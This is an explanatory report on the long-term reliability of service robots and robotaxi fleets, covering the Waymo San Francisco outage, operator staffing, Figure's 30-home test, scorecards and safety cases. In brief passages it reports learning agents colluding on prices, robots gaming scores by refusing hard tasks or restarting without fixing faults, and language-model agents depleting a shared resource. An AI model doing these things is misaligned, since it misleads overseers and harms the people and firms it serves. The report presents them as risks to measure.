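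Sharing lessons needs the most care because one robot's mistake can spread to the others. If a kitchen robot wrongly concludes that blue boxes contain leftovers, it may throw out a colleague's lunch. If it shares that conclusion with robots on twelve floors, they may throw out lunches throughout the building. A site could let robots share sightings automatically but have a person approve lessons before they spread.

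### Why spare robots fail together

Suppose a job needs one working robot, the site has two, and each is out of service 5 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of the time. Now suppose a shared fault, such as a bad update or a network failure, disables both robots 1 percent of the time, and separate, independent faults make up the rest of each robot's 5 percent. Both are then out about 1.2 percent of the time.

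| Robots at the site | Hours a year with none working, if failures are independent | Hours a year with none working, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 | 438 |
| 2 | 22 | 102 |
| 3 | 1 | 88 |

The second robot is still worth having, but the third saves only 14 hours a year, and no number of spares can bring the total below 88 hours. The site would do better to reduce the shared fault, for instance by adding a second network or keeping one robot on the previous software version. Buying a robot from another manufacturer would also help, but the site would again have to get different makes to work together.

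Driverless taxis provide the best-documented examples because these embodied agents already work in fleets of hundreds or thousands. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026), but the cause was still under investigation the next day.

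Robots can share a weakness that only some of them have shown. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that the American company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Most of the recalled cars had presumably never done this, but a spare car with the same weakness could fail in the same way.

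### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

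This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but their requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog. Cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages of the outage and that the trouble grew in the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later.

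The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Gioino puts the San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* more precisely reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so many cars must have stopped more than once.

People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency staff had trouble reaching Waymo, calling its hotline 31 times and once waiting 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

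Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars could mostly handle the intersections. But the rule that made them request confirmation was part of their design, and it relied on only a few cars requesting it at a time.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. If remote staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may give a car permission to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse.

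Waymo responded with an update that tells its cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should greatly reduce the number of requests, but because the update goes to the entire fleet, an error in it would reach every car.

A power cut in an office building would cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. The docks, lifts, automatic doors and wireless network could all fail at once, leaving every robot in need of help and unable to call for it. Each robot needs its own place to park when it can't reach anyone, so that they don't all head for the same spot.

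### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 50 robots, each robot asks for help every 5 hours on average, and each request takes an operator 6 minutes. The fleet then makes an average of 10 requests an hour, which is 60 minutes of work, enough to occupy one operator full time.

One operator is not enough, however. Requests arrive at random, and an operator with no spare time can never catch up after a busy spell, so the queue keeps growing. If the time per request also varies randomly, standard queueing formulas show that with two operators, about a third of requests have to wait and the average wait is about 2 minutes across all requests.

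On an ordinary day, each of the two operators is idle half the time. If a power cut makes all 50 robots ask for help at once, the operators face 300 minutes of work, which takes 150 minutes when split between them, even if no robot asks twice. The average robot waits 72 minutes before anyone starts to help it.

Clearing that queue in 12 minutes would take 25 operators, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do the rest of the year. Reducing the work is more practical. If all 50 robots send the same question, one operator should be able to answer it once for all of them. The software can also put a robot that blocks a lift ahead of one parked harmlessly in a corner.

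Real staffing can be thinner than in this example. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The workers answer questions and don't continuously watch the cars. Outsiders can't tell whether 70 is enough, because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often their cars need help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings want to require additional permits for fleets above a certain size, so that companies have to show they can handle a large-scale failure. A company that has planned for such a failure should be able to do the example's calculation with its own numbers.

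### Robots with different owners

The robots at Changi have different makers but work for one hospital, which can set the rules for all of them. In a shared office building, a cleaning company's robot may meet a courier's robot in a narrow corridor, and nobody is in charge of both.

In the corridor example, the robot that backed out lost 60 seconds and the other lost 20. Each company therefore has a reason to program its robot never to back out. If both do so, the robots will stay stuck until a person comes. Giving priority to the more urgent job doesn't solve this, because each company can mark all its jobs as urgent.

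On public roads, traffic law settles much of this. Waymo and Tesla both run robotaxis in Austin, and the companies don't have to negotiate which car goes first. A landlord could set similar rules through a booking system for corridors and lifts that treats every company's robots alike, and could allow each company perhaps five urgent requests a day.

Software agents can overuse a shared resource even when they would all gain from restraint. In a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues, language models played villagers who shared a resource, such as a fishing lake, and decided each month how much to take. Most models used it up, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Those models are old by now and the agents had no bodies, so the result doesn't predict how robots from competing companies will share a few chargers, but it is a reason to test how they do.

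Pricing programs have had the opposite problem, cooperating when they should have competed. In simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple learning programs kept prices high without communicating. Two companies' robots might similarly learn to leave each other room at the lift and crowd out a third company's, but this is a guess from simulations that did not test robots.

A robot should treat a message from another company's robot as information, not as an instruction it has to follow. If the courier's robot asks the kitchen robot to hand over a parcel, a person with the right permissions has to approve it. Both companies should record the time of any handover and the two robots involved, because otherwise they will have no way to settle which robot dropped the parcel if it is dropped.

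## Measuring reliability over months

An office buying a kitchen robot, or a landlord deciding whether to allow one in a shared corridor, will probably first ask for its success rate. In September 2026, Figure AI published an unusually strict test of success rate. Its humanoid completed 56 percent of whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 percent for a model that lacked part of the training. This is good evidence that robots are coping better with new places, but weak evidence of how well one would work in any single place over a month.

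### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and did no training in them, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026). The robot ran a new model called Helix 2.5 and had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure had trained the model on these tasks elsewhere, with different toys, towels and bedding.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes Figure's rules for testing its robot. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. A folded towel counted only if its four corners came within an inch of meeting. Figure gave no credit for partly completed tasks and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. It also used one fixed version of the model for each task, so nobody could tune the robot between homes.

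The comparison model had the same design and task training, but Figure had not pretrained it on Index, the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the count for Helix 2.5 as 237 of 420 attempts and the comparison model's rate as 8.3 percent rather than 9. At either rate, the gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance.

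These company figures have not had independent peer review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out. Adcock posted about four hours of video from the homes, which averages 34 seconds per attempt, so the video probably doesn't show every attempt in full.

The 56 percent figure is also less precise than it would be if the 420 attempts were independent. The margin of error would then be about 5 percentage points, but attempts in the same home share its furniture and lighting. In the extreme case, the robot would always succeed in 17 homes and always fail in the other 13, so the effective sample would be 30 homes and the margin about 18 points. The published average would be the same if the robot failed almost half the time in every home.

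Resets between trials matter more when measuring reliability over a month of service. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure set out the objects again before every trial, so a toy that the robot pushed under the sofa could not affect the next attempt. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment. Figure also cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

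Even a much higher success rate would not measure how much work the failures cause. If the kitchen robot fails 30 times a month by leaving a mug on the counter, and a colleague needs 30 seconds to put each one away, people lose 15 minutes. If it instead jams the dishwasher 30 times, and each jam takes 40 minutes to clear, they lose 20 hours.

### A scorecard for long service

He et al. want anyone who claims a robot can work for long periods to publish a set of measures alongside its success rate.

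| Measure | How to calculate it | What a success rate would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention minutes | Add up the time people spend correcting, rescuing, resetting and teaching the robot | Colleagues who straighten the rack before each load |
| Downtime by cause | Divide the minutes out of service by the scheduled minutes, and list charging, repair, resets, software and safety stops separately | Tasks nobody requested because the robot was broken |
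| Recovery time | Measure from the detection of a fault until the robot works alone again | A robot that needs an hour to recover from a small jam |
| Repeat failures | Divide the recovered faults that return within a set period by all recovered faults | The same jam every afternoon |
| Stale-memory errors | Divide the failures caused by an outdated memory by all failures that involved memory | Trips to a cupboard that no longer holds the mugs |
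| Wear | Divide the useful work by the energy, wear or maintenance it cost | Fast work that ruins a gripper every week |

Some of these measures can mislead. Recovery time starts when someone or something detects the fault, so a muted microphone that nobody notices until evening could count as a five-minute problem. Stale-memory errors are measured as a share of all memory failures, so the rate can rise while the robot improves. If an update cuts stale-memory errors from 10 to 5 and all memory failures from 40 to 10, the rate rises from 25 to 50 percent. An office should therefore ask for counts as well as ratios.

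The number of repeat failures also depends on the period set for counting them. When a rack jams on Monday and again on Wednesday, the second jam counts as a repeat if the period is a week, but not if it is a day.

### Two days with the same success rate

He and colleagues also combine the measures into a single objective, which is the expected total over the deployment of:

useful service − λ₁ × human minutes − λ₂ × time out of service − λ₃ × repeat failures − λ₄ × wear

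Useful service includes requested tasks and, with its own weight, helpful work that nobody requested. Each λ is a weight that sets how much a cost matters. Here is an invented log of two days in the office kitchen, with 20 requested tasks on each day:

| Day and time | Event | Human minutes | Minutes out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:20 | The robot leaves a mug on the counter (task failed) | 1 | 0 |
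| Monday 15:10 | It can't open a jar and gives up (task failed) | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday 9:40 | The rack jams (task failed) | 10 | 15 |
| Tuesday 11:15 | The rack jams again (task failed) | 10 | 15 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The robot can't charge; a technician cleans the dock and replaces a worn gripper pad | 30 | 90 |

The success rate is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, on both days. For the other score, suppose a completed task earns 1 point. The robot loses 0.1 points for each human minute, 2 for each hour out of service, 1 for a repeat failure and 2 for a new gripper pad:

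Monday: 18 − 0.2 = 17.8

Tuesday: 18 − 5 − 4 − 1 − 2 = 6

The score depends on the weights. An office with its own technician might subtract only 0.02 points per minute of human time, which would give Tuesday a score of 10. A manufacturer could choose weights that favor its robot. He and colleagues therefore prefer the full scorecard and accept a single score only if the team fixes the weights beforehand and publishes every component.

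A robot can also improve its score by refusing hard tasks, passing them to people, or restarting after every fault without fixing the cause. He and colleagues propose reporting how much of the requested work the robot took on and counting the human time against it. But counting interventions can tempt staff to give too little help. *Physical AI* warns that withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety, even if it makes the robot look more independent.

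The objective is subject to the constraint described earlier, that the robot must stay in safe and recoverable states throughout the deployment with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose that on Monday the robot also left the cooker on, and a colleague switched it off. Monday would still score about 17.8 even though the robot had left the safe states, and cleaning more mugs would not make up for that failure.

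If the office sets ε, the allowed chance of leaving the safe states, at 5 percent for a 30-day month, the daily chance has to stay below 0.17 percent. A two-day log can reveal a breach, but it is too short to confirm that the risk is that low.

### The 72-hour protocol

He and colleagues outline a test that a laboratory could run over a long weekend in a mock apartment or office. The robot starts with a map, basic skills and some earlier data.

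| Hours | What the robot faces |
|---|---|
| 0–12 | A first burst of tasks, mild clutter and a first decision about charging |
| 12–24 | People's repeated habits, and low-risk chances to help without being asked |
| 24–36 | Moved objects, changed lighting and a blocked route |
| 36–48 | A helpful habit that people no longer want |
| 48–60 | Supplies that run out, a calibration check and a noisy sensor |
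| 60–72 | Overlapping tasks, with a limited number of rescues |

The organisers would publish the scoring rules and the program that generates the events, but keep the actual events secret. They would also test deliberately flawed robots, such as one that never discards old memories and one that turns down most of its work. If these robots' scorecards look alike, the test isn't measuring what it should.

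He and colleagues propose this protocol but report no results from it. It would be much longer than the test in *Habilis-β* (2026), in which a robot repeats a fixed task, typically for one hour. In that test, researchers reset the scene only when necessary and count an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator aborts the run.

Three days would still be too short to show much wear or whether the robot can learn a weekly routine. Most of the disturbances would also happen only once or twice, so a robot could do well by luck. Ten repeats would give a fairer comparison, but they would occupy the mock apartment for a month.

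### What a run without failures proves

Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/T

By the statistical rule of three, if a system runs for T hours without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour, at 95% confidence. Even if Figure's 200-hour livestream had been free of failures, the true rate could be as high as 3/200 per hour, or one failure every 67 hours. A robot that ran continuously at that rate would fail about 11 times a month. The true rate may be far lower, since 3/T is only an upper limit.

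| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one robot | With 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure a week | 504 | 3 weeks | 5 hours |
| One failure a month | 2,190 | 3 months | 22 hours |
| One failure a year | about 26,000 | 3 years | 11 days |
| One serious injury per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |

A mean time between failures of one year is a modest goal for a machine that works among people, but even a robot with a true mean of ten years has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in the 26,000-hour test. After one failure, the manufacturer needs about 41,600 hours in total, with no further failures, to support the one-year claim.

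The manufacturer also has to report every run. A robot that fails every 67 hours on average has a 5 percent chance of getting through 200 hours without a failure. If the company tries 20 such runs, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one failure-free run, which it could publish as proof of reliability.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumption of a constant failure rate does not hold for parts that wear out. Thirty-six new robots can run for a total of 26,000 hours in a month, but each will have run for at most 730. If a wrist cable typically breaks after 5,000 hours, all 36 robots will pass a month-long test. In continuous service, their cables will start to break about seven months after installation, many of them within a few weeks of each other.

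The 36 robots aren't independent either, because they share software and perhaps a building. If the building has a power cut about once a year, a month-long test will probably miss it, however many robots take part. For events that affect the whole building, the company has one month of evidence, not three years.

With monthly software updates, a single robot collects at most 730 hours on each version. Even a month without failures shows only that the version fails less than once every 243 hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues against presuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. Discarding all the old hours would still be wasteful, since a new planner may barely change how fast the joints wear. But it could easily change how often the robot drives up to the stairs, so the count of hours without a fall down the stairs would have to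 restart from zero.

Hours in one office are also weak evidence of reliability in another. Figure's test is stronger here because it covered 30 homes, and evidence about new places depends on the number of places tested rather than the hours. If none of the 30 homes had a serious accident, the rule of three means that accidents could still occur in up to about 10 percent of similar homes. The rented homes probably also had fewer pets, children and half-finished meals than homes where people live.

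These calculations all require an agreed definition of failure. Suppose the kitchen robot works 160 hours in a month and has one repair, 12 rescues by colleagues, and 30 failed tasks that needed no rescue. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise a mean time between failures of 160 hours by counting only repairs, about 12 hours by counting rescues too, or less than 4 hours by counting everything.

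Time limits and operator aborts don't catch everything that can go wrong. A robot that chips a plate but finishes on time could get through the *Habilis-β* test without an intervention. *Physical AI* points out that a robot can make all the movements of washing a cup without getting it clean, so cleanliness needs its own check. The buyer and the manufacturer should agree in writing on what counts as a failure before the run begins.

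### Near misses and deliberate faults

Testing one robot for 342 years to establish its reliability is impractical, and letting robots fail until there is enough data would be a poor alternative. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes failures in deployment as costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible. The remaining option is to combine operating hours with other kinds of evidence.

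A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as the robot stopping 20 centimetres closer to someone than it should have. Near misses are common enough to show a trend, whereas a doubling of the injury rate might take decades to notice. If the kitchen normally has ten near misses a month, a month with twenty would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so a technician has good reason to look for a cause.

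Turning near misses into an injury rate is much harder. At ten near misses a month, an injury would happen on average about every eight years if one near miss in 1,000 causes injury, but every ten months if one in 100 does. Nobody has good figures for this ratio in humanoids, and it will differ between hazards. Counts of close approaches also can't be used to predict a battery fire. The software should log near misses automatically, because people stop reporting them if they expect blame.

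Engineers can also put an upper limit on a failure rate through fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately, as Wang's RoboVac tool does. Suppose they cover the robot's camera 300 times while pushing a padded dummy towards it, and the robot stops every time. At 95 percent confidence, the stop fails in no more than 1 percent of such cases. If the camera fails about once a year in normal use, a camera failure would cause the stop to fail at most about once a century.

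That multiplication is valid only if real faults resemble the injected ones. Grease that builds up on a lens over six weeks may affect the robot differently from a cover placed over it suddenly. Engineers also inject only the faults they have thought of, so the method works best for checking known weaknesses after each update.

### A simulated copy of the site

He et al. suggest testing robots in digital twins, simulated copies of a site that run for long periods without a reset. In the simulation, objects move, supplies run out, batteries drain and people follow their habits with small variations. An office could use one to compare two charging schedules over 1,000 simulated months before trying either.

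The simulation's accuracy depends on how well it models the kitchen. Engineers can check this by using it to predict the next month's scorecard before the month begins. If it predicts 60 minutes of human help and the log shows 150, the simulation is missing something, such as colleagues who stack wet mugs on the robot's tray. Engineers can add this to the simulation and predict the following month.

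A twin that predicts ordinary days well may still be wrong about rare ones. If the simulated floor never gets wet, 1,000 simulated months without a slip are no evidence of how the robot would cope with a spilled jug. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that physical tests are limited too, both in the range of situations they cover and in how long they last. The team could sensibly use the twin to find the situations most likely to cause trouble, then stage them in the real kitchen.

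### Safety arguments and staged permissions

A safety argument, often called a safety case or assurance case, is a document that explains why a particular robot is safe enough for a particular job. It links each claim to evidence and lists the conditions that must remain true.

| Part | Example for the kitchen robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | A collision seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours |
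| Reasoning | A separate safety controller stops the robot before it reaches a person, whatever the policy does |
| Evidence | The controller's certificate, monthly measurements of stopping time, and the results of fault injection |
| Assumptions | People walk at no more than 1.6 metres per second, and the robot carries no more than 5 kg |
| Reasons to review it | New brakes, a new gripper, a near miss or a different room |

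The argument can make the claim credible without three million hours of operation in the kitchen, because most of the support comes from the safety controller's certificate and the office can keep checking the assumptions on site. If someone runs through the kitchen every lunchtime, the assumption about walking speed is wrong, and the office knows which part of the argument to revise.

A well-organized document can still omit hazards. This one covers collisions but not bleach or a burning battery. The people who write such documents usually want the robot approved, so someone outside the project should check for gaps.

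*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels for grading such claims, from T0, where trustworthiness has not been substantiated, to T5, where trust is sustained while the system changes under proper control. Each grade applies to one robot, with its particular tasks, surroundings, lines of authority and evidence. The levels are meant for comparing systems and planning deployments, not for certifying them.

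An office can also limit the harm while it gathers evidence, by widening the robot's permissions in stages:

| Stage | What the robot may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handle plastic cups at night in a locked kitchen | 600 tasks without a drop |
| 2 | Do the same during the day, with a colleague watching | A month without contact, and an approved safety argument for collisions |
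| 3 | Handle glass and work unwatched | Three months with less than an hour of human help in each |
| 4 | Use the cooker | A test of the cooker's automatic cut-off, and an approved safety argument for heat |

Mistakes do little harm in the early stages, when a dropped cup bounces and nobody is in the way. These easy conditions are also the main limitation of the early stages as evidence. Handling six hundred plastic cups reveals little about the grip needed for a wet wine glass, and a month of working at night reveals nothing about how the robot behaves around people.

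The daytime stage has the same problem with collisions. At 50 encounters a day, a month of 20 working days gives 1,000 encounters. If none of them involves contact, that shows only that the chance of contact is below about 3 in 1,000 per encounter. Showing that it is below one in 10,000, the chance in the earlier collision example, takes 30,000 encounters without contact, or 600 working days. A month of testing can reveal an obvious problem, but the case for letting the robot work among people has to depend on the safety controller.

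Permissions should narrow again when the evidence behind them no longer applies. After a change of gripper, for instance, the robot would go back to handling only plastic cups until it had completed another 600 tasks, which takes about a month. The office may find this annoying, and managers under pressure will be tempted to skip it. Writing the rule into the purchase contract makes it harder to skip.
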